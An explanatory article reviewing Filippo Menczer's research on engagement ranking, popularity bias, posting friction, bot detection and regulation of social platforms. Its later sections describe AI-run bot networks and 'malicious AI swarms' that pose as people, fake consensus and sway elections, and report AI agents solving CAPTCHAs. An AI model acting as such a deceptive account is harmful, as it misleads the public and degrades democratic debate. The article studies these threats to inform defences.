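# Filippo Menczer on platform accountability, friction and researcher access to data

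## Why Menczer thinks popular posts are not the best posts

Filippo Menczer is a computer scientist who studies how true and false information spreads through social media. He is a Distinguished Professor at Indiana University and directs its Observatory on Social Media, according to the university's *Filippo Menczer* page. He and his team launched the Observatory in May 2016, according to MeriTalk's *Q&A* with him, and it offers several public tools. Botometer estimates how likely it is that software runs an account. On Twitter (now X), it compared about 1,200 features of an account, such as its friends, its language and the timing of its posts, with those of tens of thousands of known bots. The team announced a version for Bluesky in the Observatory's *New OSoMe tools* (2026). This version also scores how closely an account's posts resemble the output of AI-powered bots. Hoaxy maps how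 a claim spreads from one account to the next. Fakey is a news literacy game that imitates a social media feed.

In his essays for general readers, Menczer has argued repeatedly since 2020 that the posts people see most are often not the best ones, partly because of how platforms sort posts.

Someone who follows a few hundred accounts may have thousands of unread posts, so software has to put them in some order. The simplest order is newest first, but Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok rely heavily on engagement, meaning the likes, comments, shares and clicks a post receives. Their software records what people engage with, predicts which posts will attract more engagement, and puts those at the top of the feed. This engagement-based ranking reinforces itself, because more people see the posts at the top, and those posts then collect more of the engagement that put them there.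 The ranking therefore promotes what is already popular, whatever its quality, which Menczer calls popularity bias.

### The argument

Menczer set out his argument, which has six premises, across two essays. He wrote *Information Overload Helps Fake News Spread, and Social Media Knows It* with Thomas Hills, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, for Scientific American in 2020. He published *Facebook's algorithms fueled massive foreign propaganda campaigns during the 2020 election* in The Conversation in September 2021.

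1. People can attend to only a small part of what reaches them. Menczer and Hills describe a simulation by Lilian Weng and colleagues in which users saw only the top few items in their feeds and no item was any better than another. A few items still went viral while most sank, much as on real platforms, so virality alone is no evidence of merit.
2. Early engagement is a noisy sign of quality. When few people have seen a post, its likes depend heavily on who those people happened to be.
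3. Ranking amplifies the noise. A post that gets lucky early moves up, more people see it, and their likes move it up again.
4. People copy what looks popular. If everyone around you starts running, it is usually wiser to run as well and ask questions later. Online, people who meet an idea repeatedly are more likely to adopt it and pass it on, a pattern that researchers call complex contagion.
5. Online crowds are neither diverse nor independent. Pooled judgments tend to beat individual ones, but only when the people in the crowd differ and judge separately. On social media people mostly connect with others like themselves, and their friends influence one another.
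6. Manipulators can fake popularity. Trolls and social bots (accounts that software wholly or partly runs while they pose as people) can boost a post until ranking software and human readers alike take it for a favourite. In 2017 Menczer's group estimated that up to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots.

Only the last premise involves deliberate deception. The others would hold even if every user were honest, so Menczer does not think deleting fake accounts is enough. He wants platforms to rely less on engagement when ranking posts and to add friction, meaning design features that make posting or sharing slower, harder or more expensive.

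Menczer's real-world example comes from an internal Facebook report that Technology Review obtained. Before the 2020 US election, troll farms based in Eastern Europe reached 140 million Americans a month. Three quarters of those people had never followed any of the troll farms' pages; Facebook's recommendation system had put the posts in their feeds. The troll farms copied posts that had already drawn high engagement and published them as their own.

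The premise about crowds is the one that other researchers dispute most sharply. Menczer and Hills hold that Twitter users live in political echo chambers so extreme that a user's leanings can be predicted from those of their connections. The media scholar Axel Bruns (2026), on his blog, calls the echo chamber hypothesis "nonsensical". But the argument requires only that people's choices influence one another, not that they live in completely closed echo chambers, and there is good evidence of such influence. In 2006 Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 14,000 volunteers music to download. Groups of listeners who could see what others chose drifted towards different favourites, while preferences stayed fairly stable across groups who could not.

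### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how an early error can last. Suppose that 60% of viewers like post A, 50% like post B, and likes are a fair measure of quality. After five viewers each, B is ahead about 26% of the time and the two are tied about 24% of the time, so the better post leads only half the time. After 500 viewers each, B is ahead less than 0.1% of the time, so waiting for more viewers would show which post is better.

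After those first five viewers, B leads by four likes to two, so the feed ranks it first. Of the next 100 people, 90 see B and only 10 scroll down to A. On average, B gains 45 likes and A gains 6. The totals are now 49 to 8, which makes B look like the much better post.

Eight of A's 15 viewers liked it (53%), compared with 49 of B's 95 (52%). A feed that ranked posts by likes per viewer would by now have put A back on top, while one that ranked them by total likes would keep B there indefinitely. If nobody scrolled down as far as A, its rate would stay at two in five and neither method would correct the mistake.

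### A simulated market

Menczer co-wrote *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017), which studied this kind of contest on a larger scale. The simulation has a fixed set of items, each with a random quality score between 0 and 1. Simulated users pick one item at a time, making a million picks per run, and the researchers ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

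The popularity bias, β, is the probability that a pick depends on an item's popularity; otherwise, the chance of picking an item is proportional to its quality. The exploration cost, α, sets how steeply attention falls with rank. When a pick depends on popularity, an item at rank *r* is chosen with probability proportional to *r*^(−α). If α is 1, the tenth item gets a tenth as many of these picks as the top one. If α is 2, it gets a hundredth. If α is 0, every item is equally likely to be chosen in these picks.

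With no popularity bias, the average quality of the picks is about 0.67. With nothing but popularity it is 0.5, no better than choosing at random. When α, the exploration cost, is small, quality declines steadily between the two, because picks based on popularity are nearly random and only dilute the informed ones. At higher exploration costs, however, a moderate popularity bias raises average quality. The study's best result came at α = 1 and β of about 0.4, where popularity passes on what earlier users learned about quality, as its defenders hope. When α rises to 2, users look at little beyond the top few items, and the market settles early on mediocre ones.

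This finding is more favourable to popularity than either essay suggests. In The Conversation Menczer wrote that "popularity bias is more likely to lower the overall quality of content", and the Scientific American essay has a similar line. Both are fair summaries of what happens outside the range where popularity helps, but neither essay mentions that range. In the paper, Nematzadeh and colleagues called the picture "less dire than suggested by prior literature" and proposed that platforms tune the weight they give to popularity. Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, found a similar split with a different model, in which users can spot the best item only within a random subset. Careless use of popularity did serious damage in that model, but wise use, with a little effort from users, made the popularity and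 quality rankings agree perfectly.

A simulation like this can show that mediocre items can reach the top without bots or prejudice, but placing Facebook or TikTok on the map would require real values of α and β. Nematzadeh and colleagues suggest estimating α from how engagement drops with a post's position in the feed, but they did not do so, and β depends on the platform's own ranking software. Their simulated market also has no social network and no new items, and everyone in it agrees on a single quality score for each item. The Observatory's newest simulator, SimSoM NGen, adds social networks, recommendation algorithms and moderation policies, though its users are still synthetic.

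### The Fakey experiment

Menczer has evidence from human beings for the premise that people copy what looks popular. In *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation*, again co-authored by Menczer, Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020) analysed play in Fakey from May 2018 to November 2019. About 8,600 people, most of them in the United States, saw about 120,000 articles. Each round showed ten current articles, five from mainstream outlets and five from sources that news and fact-checking organisations had flagged as unreliable. Players could share, like, fact-check or skip each article, and earned points for sharing or liking the mainstream ones and fact-checking the others.

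Every article in Fakey showed a combined count of likes and shares, which the game drew at random, up to a maximum of a million. Randomizing the counts is the strong point of the design, because on a real feed a high count may reflect something about the article. In Fakey it didn't, so any players who responded to the count were responding to the number itself.

Players liked or shared unreliable articles more often, and fact-checked them less often, when the count was higher. With articles grouped by count, the rank correlation was 0.97 for liking and sharing and −0.97 for fact-checking. The correlations were weaker for mainstream articles, at 0.66 and −0.62.

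Those first two figures are rank correlations, so they measure how consistently one thing rises with another but not by how much, and grouping hides the differences between players. Overall, players still checked unreliable articles more often than they endorsed them. The mainstream figures suggest that a platform that hid its counts might slow the spread of good reporting as well as bad. Avram and colleagues raise this trade-off and leave it to further research.

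Fakey also differs from ordinary use of Facebook in that it tells players to look out for dubious news, gives them a fact-check button and serves them unreliable articles half the time. The researchers accept that this may have made players more suspicious than they would be in real life, but see no reason why it should alter the influence of the counts. That seems right for the direction of the effect, but the game cannot measure its size on a real feed, where the likes may come from friends and other people see what a user shares.

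### The retracted attention study

The premise about limited attention has the most awkward history. *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information* (Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues, 2017), also co-authored by Menczer, simulated a network of 1,000 users. At each step, one user either posted something new or reshared an item from a short feed, with better items more likely to be chosen. The researchers then drew realistic settings from data on a million Twitter users, whose output was on average about three quarters new posts, and about ten million Tumblr scrolling sessions, in which people stopped at 14 posts on average. They concluded in *Nature Human Behaviour* that, under those conditions, low-quality information was just as likely to go viral as high-quality information. Dozens of news outlets covered the result.

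In spring 2018 one of the team found errors in the calculations. The researchers immediately told the journal, which deliberated for almost a year over whether to correct or retract the paper, according to the blog post *Widely cited study of fake news retracted by researchers* (2019). The paper was retracted on 7 January 2019. An editor's note on the PBS NewsHour report by Akpan (2017), *Study retracted*, attributes the retraction to a software bug and a discrepancy in the modelling.

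The prediction that bad items spread as readily as good ones at realistic levels of information and attention did not hold up. Neither did the inference that limited attention is enough to explain why misinformation goes viral. The weaker result still stands that quality has less influence on what becomes popular as users receive more posts or look at fewer of them. Menczer made the same distinction when he spoke to Lee for *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted*. He called finite attention "an important ingredient", but said that by itself "it does not seem sufficient to explain the virality of misinformation".

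He also maintained that real data from Facebook and Twitter still showed that fake news was more likely to go viral than real news. But in the paper's own Facebook data, Qiu and colleagues found that 742 articles supporting true claims or debunking false ones were as likely to go viral as 383 articles supporting false claims or disputing true ones. That comparison did not come from the simulation, but the articles came from Emergent, a rumour-tracking project whose reporters picked the claims by hand, so they are a poor sample of news in general.

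The Scientific American essay appeared more than a year after the retraction and does not mention it. Menczer and Hills cite the 2017 paper as a source and report that Qiu saw "little improvement in the overall quality of those shared the most", even when simulated users preferred better items. They then write that our inability to see everything "inevitably" leads us to share things that are partly or completely untrue. The surviving result supports "more often" rather than "inevitably", but the six-premise argument requires only the weaker claim.

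## Friction: making it slower or costlier to post and share

Menczer has proposed some kind of friction in three essays since 2020. Friction makes it harder to post or share, by requiring users to solve a puzzle, click past a prompt, stop at a limit or pay a small fee. Removing a post, labelling it or changing its ranking leaves the next one just as easy to publish. A warning label is also friction if people must dismiss it before they share the post.

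Some platforms already use friction. WhatsApp limited message forwarding to five contacts at a time, and to curb bullying, Instagram began asking some users whether they were sure they wanted to post. Both examples appear in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023), which Menczer co-wrote.

### From fees for everyone to checks on the busiest accounts

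In their 2020 Scientific American essay, Menczer and Hills suggested requiring people to spend time, do mental work such as solving a puzzle, or pay a tiny fee to share information, or even to receive it. They also said platforms should treat automated posting like advertising, but didn't explain how. They saw these measures as extending existing practice, because some platforms already required phone confirmation or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software), and Twitter limited automated posting.

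Menczer narrowed the proposal in a 2021 essay for The Conversation, which The Fulcrum republished as *Facebook's algorithms fueled foreign propaganda campaigns in 2020*, by aiming CAPTCHAs and fees at "high-frequency behaviors such as automated liking and sharing". In *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views* (2024), he no longer mentioned fees. He wanted platforms to make accounts that post at very high rates prove they are human, and to combine friction with education, such as nudging users to reshare accurate information.

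Menczer gives two reasons for friction. First, it makes manipulation harder. Influence campaigns often depend on volume, and he reports finding accounts that published tens or hundreds of thousands of posts in a single day. A delay or fee that an ordinary user would barely notice adds up quickly at that rate. Second, people who receive fewer posts can give more attention to each. This relies on the finding that quality counts for less as feeds get fuller, the part of the attention research that still stands after the 2019 retraction.

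Menczer also prefers prevention to taking accounts down one at a time, which he compares to whack-a-mole. In 2020 he and Hills asked who decides what is fake and whether the people who apply the labels can be trusted. Friction avoids this problem because a puzzle or a fee is the same for true and false posts, so nobody has to decide which is which. The drawback is that friction slows true posts just as much.

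### What a tiny fee would do

Suppose a platform charged $0.001 a post. An account that posts 10,000 times a day would pay $10 a day, and so would a network of 1,000 accounts that post ten times each. A check triggered by a high posting rate would catch the single account but miss the network, because none of its accounts posts more than a keen human user might. The 2024 proposal therefore burdens ordinary users less than the 2020 one, but it is also easier to evade.

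At a tenth of a cent per post, a network of 1,000 accounts that each post ten times a day would pay $3,650 a year, and a person who posts ten times a day would pay $3.65. That might deter a spammer with thin margins, but it would hardly deter a government. If the fee were a hundred times higher, the network would pay $1,000 a day, but the person would pay $1 a day, and poorer users would be the first to stop posting. If the platform made each account's first ten posts a day free, the network would pay nothing.

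Twitter capped accounts at 2,400 tweets a day, but *Elon Musk is wrong* (Menczer, 2022) described accounts that got around the cap by deleting posts and published tens of thousands a day. A posting fee would avoid this problem only if the platform charged it when a user posts and didn't refund deleted posts.

Requiring busy accounts to prove that they are human also hinders legitimate users who post a lot, such as newsrooms and people reporting live from a protest or a flood. An automated account that publishes weather warnings would fail the check. The older idea of treating automated posting like advertising may suit such automated accounts better, if it lets them declare that they are automated and pay to post.

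### The simulation with Jahn

Jahn and colleagues tested friction in SimSoM, an agent-based model from Menczer's group in which 1,000 simulated users each act by simple rules. Each user sees the 15 latest posts from the accounts they follow. When users act, they publish something new half the time and reshare a post from their feed the other half.

Every post has two scores between 0 and 1, one for quality and one for how appealing it looks, which the paper calls "engagement". The model draws the two independently, and low scores are more common than high ones. At first users can't recognise quality, so they choose what to reshare by appeal. A post with an appeal score of 0.8 is twice as likely to be reshared as one with a score of 0.4.

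When a user is about to reshare, a friction prompt stops them with probability *f*, either because they think better of it or because they fail a quiz. Users who have already met a prompt can also learn from it. Each time they reshare again, they choose by quality instead of appeal with probability *ℓ*. The researchers tried 813 combinations of *f* and *ℓ* and ran each one 50 times.

Without learning, friction reduced the number of posts shared but did not improve their average quality. Combining a little friction with a little learning raised quality. At *f* = 0.1, which stops one reshare in ten, average quality reached about 0.41 when *ℓ* was 0.5 and about 0.47 when *ℓ* was 1, an increase of more than a third. Even *ℓ* = 0.1 helped significantly. Raising *f* above 0.1 did not improve quality further, because the prompts kept stopping people who had already learned to choose well.

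Jahn and colleagues also measured whether higher-quality posts became more popular, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation stayed near zero without learning and peaked at 0.139, so popularity remained a poor guide to quality even at the best setting.

The finding that friction alone does not improve quality follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. The prompts stopped good and bad reshares alike, and users chose by a score unrelated to quality, so there was no reason for the mix to change. The model also leaves out both of Menczer's reasons for wanting friction. It has no manipulators for whom posting in volume becomes harder, and its users choose no more carefully when fewer posts arrive. The result therefore doesn't count against those reasons, but it suggests that slowing honest users down is not enough by itself.

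The success of light friction in the model depends on the generous assumption that users don't forget more as time passes. At *f* = 0.1, a user has a 5% chance of being stopped at each action, so after 60 actions about 95% of users have met at least one prompt. The researchers chose values of *ℓ* below 1 to allow for lapses and forgetting, but *ℓ* stays the same no matter how much time passes after a user sees a prompt.

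### The experiment they want to run

Jahn and colleagues propose a field experiment to test whether real people learn this way. Users about to like or share a post would sometimes get a short multiple-choice quiz on the platform's community standards, such as how the platform defines misinformation. A control group would get no quiz. The researchers would compare how much each group engaged with low-quality and high-quality posts, perhaps counting a post as low-quality if it broke the standards.

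The quizzes would appear at random, so the platform could run them without classifying any posts, though someone would still have to classify posts to measure the effect. The question of who decides also partly returns, because the platform writes the rules taught in the quizzes.

Independent researchers can't change the interface of a platform like Twitter, so they may have to use an imitation feed such as Fakey, the Observatory's news game. They could fill it with posts from people's own feeds, which are realistic but may contain little misinformation, and they would have to label every post. A curated feed solves both problems, but it means deliberately showing people false posts.

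The team had not run the experiment when the journal version, Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues' *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (2025), appeared. Its abstract puts the proposed experiment first and calls the simulations preliminary. In a University of Copenhagen press release that November, *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* (2025), the researchers still described real-world testing as their next step. They hoped a large platform would help and planned to use a simulated one if none did.

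### Prompts on Facebook and Twitter

Platforms have tried simpler prompts on a much larger scale. Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, reported a randomised test there in *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* (2022). When people in one group tried to share a link about COVID-19, a message gave them basic information about the website, pointed them to Facebook's COVID-19 pages and asked whether they wanted to continue. The other group shared as usual.

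People who saw the message abandoned 45.82% of those shares. Views of posts that fact-checkers had marked as misinformation fell by 5.25%, and by 12.90% for health links. Total views fell by only 0.44% and 1.53% respectively, so misinformation became a smaller part of what people saw.

That is a better result than friction alone produced in the simulation, but the message also carried information and appeared only on one sensitive topic, so the pause may not explain the result. It is also unclear how much people reflected. They pressed "Go back" in just 4.51% of cases, and about nine in ten of the abandoned shares ended with a click outside the message, which could just as easily be impatience.

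The effect also partly wore off. Among people who saw the message at least ten times, the rate of abandoned shares fell by 25 percentage points between the first viewing and the tenth, although it levelled off around the fifth. In Jahn's model, the lesson never fades, which looks optimistic given this result.

From 20 October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Twitter's retweet button encouraged people to add a comment before sharing any tweet, regardless of its content. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, studied more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets and found that the change significantly reduced sharing, and did so significantly more for left-wing outlets than for right-wing ones. A platform that uses friction to avoid judging individual posts may therefore still face accusations of political bias.

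The most useful comparison is a randomised experiment that Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) ran on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections. They tested an extra confirmation click, fact-checks, a request to consider the content carefully, and a message raising awareness of misinformation. The awareness message worked best, reducing the sharing of false news and increasing the sharing of true content. This matches the simulation's main finding that what people learn from a prompt matters more than the delay.

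It is uncertain whether platforms would adopt these measures widely. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The case against efficiency* that platforms often put efficiency first to maximise advertising revenue and engagement, and that this harms deliberation and trust. Facebook lost few views in its test, but the prompt covered only links about COVID-19. A company that depends on advertising has an obvious reason not to extend a prompt that stops nearly half of attempted shares to all content.

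### Proving that a user is human

Menczer's 2024 proposal also needs a reliable way to tell people from software, and CAPTCHAs are becoming less reliable. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), the best AI agents still scored 53.3 points below humans. On a different set of puzzles, Song, Su and colleagues found in *HLL* (2026) that the best of eight agents solved 90% on clean web pages. Agents did worse on cluttered pages and when the test also checked how they had reached the answer. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

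CAPTCHAs that software can solve could still make automated posting more expensive, because solving them takes computing time, but they would no longer show that a user is human. Stronger proof usually requires a phone number or an identity document, and both can reveal who the person is.

When Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and talked of authenticating all humans, Menczer replied that this was neither easy nor necessarily effective, and that removing anonymity could harm vulnerable groups. The digital rights group EFF likewise saw no easy way to require verification without damaging free speech and "wreaking havoc for some users". Rest of World's *Why Elon Musk's ambition to have Twitter "authenticate all real humans" …* describes one such user, Alita, a trans woman in Saudi Arabia who goes by a screen name. She received death threats and calls for her arrest after a recording circulated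 of her talking in a Twitter audio room about leaving Islam.

The 2022 warning and the 2024 proposal are compatible as long as platforms check only very busy accounts and solving a puzzle is enough to pass. They become harder to reconcile as the puzzles stop working. To catch the network of 1,000 slow accounts in the example above, a platform would have to check almost everyone. If the check involved identity documents, Alita would have to hand hers over too.

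Even a perfect test would leave much misinformation in place. Yang and Menczer (2022) found that verified, high-profile accounts had openly spread misinformation about COVID-19 on both Twitter and Facebook. They also note that many accounts mix the behaviour of bots and people, so any attempt to separate authentic from inauthentic accounts will produce mistakes.

### Charging for reach instead

Margolin and Wang (2025), in *Creating a Cost to Spread Misinformation on Social Media*, diagnose the problem much as Menczer does. Posting costs almost nothing, and nobody can predict which posts will go viral. People who want a large audience and have no reputation to lose therefore do best by flooding a platform with variations and seeing which one spreads. Margolin and Wang call this "propagation hunting".

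Under their remedy, anyone who wanted a post to be eligible to spread widely would have to attest that it was true and accept some liability for any harm it caused. Ordinary posting would require neither. They expect the rule to have little effect on people who post in good faith, because most of them gain little from reaching strangers.

In principle, this handles the earlier example better than a tiny fee or a check on busy accounts. Someone who wanted 10,000 posts to spread would take on 10,000 liabilities, whether the posts came from one account or 1,000, while a person chatting with friends would owe nothing. But somebody would have to rule on which posts were false or harmful and be able to find the person responsible. The scheme therefore raises both of Menczer's concerns, about who decides and about the risk to anonymous users.

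Another option is to change the reward for sharing by adding a "trust" button next to the like button, so that accurate but dull posts can also earn approval. This wouldn't slow users down or require them to prove who they are. But fake accounts could press "trust" as easily as "like", so the button might need some friction too.

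## Generative AI, elections and the case for limiting what spreads

A person used to have to write a convincing fake account's posts and answer replies. In his October 2024 essay on foreign influence campaigns, Menczer wrote that generative AI makes believable accounts much easier and cheaper to create and manage, and that such accounts can now interact with people nonstop.

By February 2026, Menczer was worried less about any single false post than about how many people would seem to agree with it. In an essay for The Conversation, republished by Stuff, he warned of "synthetic consensus", in which accounts that misrepresent who runs them create a false impression that many people share a view. People are inclined to believe what others seem to believe, so the apparent agreement can still sway them after fact-checkers have debunked the individual claims. His example is a network of AI-run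 accounts that makes opposition to a candidate look widespread and bipartisan.

The fullest account is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a policy article that Menczer co-wrote and Science published in January 2026. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older campaigns tended to repeat the same message on a rigid schedule, which made them easier to spot.

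Swarms can swing an election only if the accounts exist, change what people see, and then change how people vote. There is less evidence for each step than for the one before it.

### Do the accounts exist?

The best-documented case is a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that Yang and Menczer describe in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023). They named it "fox8" after one of the websites it promoted. Its operator apparently used ChatGPT to write posts and replies, and didn't check them all. When ChatGPT refused a request, the bots sometimes posted the refusal, including the phrase "as an AI language model".

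Yang and Menczer searched for that phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. Most were probably harmless, since 76 in a sample of 100 looked like people sharing ChatGPT's output. But some of the others in the sample kept linking to the same three dubious websites, and 1,140 of all the accounts had linked to at least one. These accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They posted stolen selfies and followed and replied to one another.

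About four fifths of the 1,205 giveaway tweets were refusals to write harmful or hateful content. Harmless requests rarely left a trace, so this figure doesn't show what share of the bots' total output was hateful. The search also could not detect operators who filtered out the refusals. Menczer calls fox8 the tip of the iceberg, which is plausible, but the study doesn't show how many more such bots there are. In 2023 he and Yang believed such bots were still rare on Twitter.

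A second study, *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (Yang, Singh and Menczer, 2024), does estimate how common one kind of fake account was. The researchers collected 1,420 Twitter accounts whose profile pictures came from generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. The accounts spread scams and spam or amplified other people's posts. Because the generators always put the eyes in the same place, the researchers could search for more such accounts in a random sample of 254,275 active accounts.

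Software picked out 1,181 pictures with the eyes in the right position, and two of the researchers inspected each one. They agreed that 54 were highly likely to be AI-generated, or 113 if they counted the less certain cases, which is 0.021% to 0.044% of the sample. On a platform with about 40 million daily users, that would be between 8,537 and 17,864 accounts, which Menczer rounds to "at least 10,000". *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker and colleagues, 2024) used a different method on about 15 million profile pictures and found a similar figure, 0.052%.

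Both figures are probably too low, because newer image generators don't leave the same clue. Menczer's account of the timing is less reliable. He wrote in 2024 that the estimate predated Elon Musk sharply cutting the platform's trust and safety teams, but Yang and colleagues drew their sample on 1 June 2023, seven months after Musk took over.

There is also evidence of political use. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, another author of the Science article, points to a Russia-linked network of 968 X accounts that posed as Americans, which the US Justice Department said it had disrupted in July 2024. He describes the network as AI-enhanced.

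None of this quite amounts to a swarm. The fox8 bots followed preset rules and used ChatGPT only to write and chat, so they lacked the independence and adaptability that Schroeder and colleagues describe. When Menczer wrote in 2026 that "these tactics are already being deployed", he had good evidence for AI-written posts and faked engagement, but much less evidence for agents that learn from their audience and adjust.

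### Do they change what people see?

Here Menczer relies mainly on a simulation. *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used SimSoM, the simulator from the friction study with Jahn. This time the researchers connected the simulated users like a real network of about 10,000 Twitter accounts and added fake accounts that tried to spread bad content. They varied three tactics: infiltration (getting real users to follow the fake accounts), deception (posting content that is hard to resist) and flooding (giving the fake accounts' content extra exposure).

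"Quality" in this model is a score from 0 to 1 that represents things like the accuracy of a claim or the originality of an idea. The model assigns these scores without using ratings of actual posts. Real users' posts mostly get high scores, averaging about 0.9, and every post from a fake account gets a zero. Users choose what to reshare by its appeal, popularity and recency, none of which depends on quality among real users' posts.

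Real users' posts have an average quality of about 0.9 however they spread, so quality falls only when posts from fake accounts displace them in the feed. If half the posts in people's feeds come from fake accounts, average quality halves, so a drop of more than 50% means, approximately, that more than half of what people saw came from fake accounts. The model measures only this displacement, and the result would be the same if the fake accounts posted lies, adverts or gibberish.

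That drop occurred when each real user had a 10% chance of following each fake account. Adding either flooding or deception reduced quality to 40% of its normal level, and adding both reduced it to 30%. The last result is the 70% reduction in Menczer's 2024 essay, so that reduction requires all three tactics at their maximum settings.

A 10% chance that a real user follows any given fake account is a high level of infiltration. In the preprint of the study, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2019) set the number of fake accounts at 5% of the number of real ones, or about 500. Each user would therefore follow about 50 fake accounts, on top of about 180 real ones, and each fake account would have about 1,000 real followers. By comparison, the fox8 bots averaged 74 followers, about 14 of which were other fox8 bots, and the largest group of accounts with AI-generated faces averaged ten followers.

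When users had only a 1% chance of following each fake account, quality stayed at roughly 70% of its normal level even with flooding or deception at the maximum. The damage therefore depends heavily on how many real people the fake accounts can attract, which the model takes as given. Menczer argues that AI will raise that number by letting an operator talk to a sports fan about the latest game and to a news junkie about current events. That could well happen, but the accounts his group has found so far were not popular.

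In the 2026 essay, Menczer wrote that the fox8 bots tricked X's recommendation algorithm and gained significant numbers of followers and influence. The 2023 paper shows that the bots replied to and retweeted one another far more than chance would explain. That could well fool a ranking system, but Yang and Menczer didn't measure whether it did.

The simulation also did not test synthetic consensus. Truong and colleagues say in the preprint that they explored only how fake accounts suppress quality, not whether those accounts can drive people towards a particular opinion. The Fakey experiment provides better evidence for that effect, since random like counts affected what people shared, but sharing an article in a game is very different from changing a political opinion.

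### Do they change votes?

Menczer wrote in the 2024 essay that it is unclear "whether online influence campaigns can sway election outcomes", because data are hard to get and it would be unethical to run realistic experiments on the public.

The best-studied case is the Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues cite research showing that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

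In July 2025, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that many people had overestimated what generative AI would do to elections. Mass persuasion is difficult, and making more content doesn't give anyone more time to read it.

Schroeder and colleagues reply that the Russian campaign depended on human labour, which limited how much it could post and how quickly it could learn from its mistakes. A swarm could write differently for each community, test many versions of a message and stay active for years. They add that AI-written text has shifted deeply held beliefs in the laboratory. They also point out that the Russian campaign aimed to spread distrust as well, so measuring opinions and turnout may miss some of its effects.

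This is a good explanation of why the future might differ from 2016, but it doesn't show that anything has changed yet. People in a laboratory study have agreed to read what the AI writes, whereas on social media they can scroll past. The article mentions deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, which shows that campaigners used AI but not that it changed how people voted.

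Menczer and the sceptics both start from the fact that attention is limited. Simon and Altay expect people to ignore most of the extra content, in which case making it easier to produce changes little. But if fake accounts win real followers, as in the simulation, their posts push other people's out of the feed. A study that measured how many real users follow and read AI-run accounts would do more to settle the disagreement than another count of the accounts.

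### Regulating what spreads

Menczer thinks the law should focus on what platforms show people and not regulate AI models. He argues that manipulators can build their own tools from open-source models and data, so a rule for AI companies would not cover them, but they still need a platform to reach an audience. In the 2024 essay he suggested that platforms could require creators to prove that their content is accurate, or to prove where it came from, before a large number of people see it.

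In 2023 Yang and Menczer wrote that a platform might have to ask an account to prove that its content was "organic", but the following year Yang and colleagues wanted evidence that the account was authentic. These are different requirements. A real person who posts a falsehood under their own name would pass a provenance test and fail an accuracy test, while an anonymous whistleblower who posts the truth might do the opposite.

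The proposal also works better against a single viral post than against synthetic consensus. Suppose the check applies to any post about to reach 100,000 people. Each of the 1,000 accounts in a swarm could post its own version of a message to 2,000 people, for a total of two million views, without triggering the check. A platform could lower the threshold, but then it would have to check many posts by ordinary users. To stop the swarm, the platform has to notice that the accounts are working together.

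Schroeder and colleagues put this kind of detection first. They want platforms to monitor traffic continuously for patterns that independent people would be very unlikely to produce, and they want outside audits. Menczer's lab works on such methods, although losing access to platform data has made the work harder. A swarm can also learn to imitate a real grassroots movement, so Schroeder and colleagues expect an arms race and hope mainly to make manipulation more expensive.

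In the Stuff essay Menczer asked for three further measures:

- **Watermarks.** AI companies would build a hidden signal into what their models produce. This sits awkwardly with his 2024 argument, because a manipulator with an open model can remove the signal, as Yang and Menczer had pointed out in 2023. Watermarks would mostly catch people who use commercial models and don't try to hide it. That would probably have included fox8.
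- **Labels.** Platforms would recognise AI-generated content and mark it as such. But a person who uses AI to write in a second language would get the same label as a bot, and a troll who types every word would get none.
- **An end to paying for inauthentic engagement.** Some platforms pay for popular posts whether or not the content is real. Stopping this would hurt scammers and spammers, but a government that wants to influence an election isn't doing it for the advertising revenue.

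The last of these probably has the fewest drawbacks, since it silences nobody. But the platform would first have to work out which engagement is fake, and it has little incentive to investigate thoroughly. Schroeder and colleagues note that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and therefore suggest publishing audited figures on bot traffic and removing noncompliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets.

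### Why he thinks moderation protects speech

These measures all limit what some accounts can do, and critics call that censorship. Menczer has been answering them since Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and promised more free speech. Supporters of light moderation often argue that truth wins in an open exchange of ideas. Menczer replied that social media is a poor example of such an exchange, because attention is limited, ranking software amplifies manipulation, and fake accounts can pass for a crowd. He argued that weaker moderation would hurt free speech because malicious users would drown out real ones.

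In the 2024 essay he also argued that the "right of free speech is not a right of exposure". A platform that declines to promote a post hasn't stopped anyone from publishing it. In the same passage he wrote that influence operations can themselves be a form of censorship, since they make authentic voices less visible.

These two arguments conflict. If a bot network censors people by making their posts harder to see, a platform that demotes a post would seem to censor its author in the same way. Denying that lost exposure is censorship would clear the platform, but it would also mean that the bots haven't censored anyone.

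Menczer could repair the argument by saying that people have no right to an audience but do have a right to compete for one fairly. An operator who runs 1,000 fake accounts competes unfairly by posing as 1,000 people, and a platform that removes those accounts makes the competition fairer. This argument justifies action against coordinated fake accounts well, but it is a much weaker case for demoting a real person whose post is wrong, because that person is posting only as themselves.

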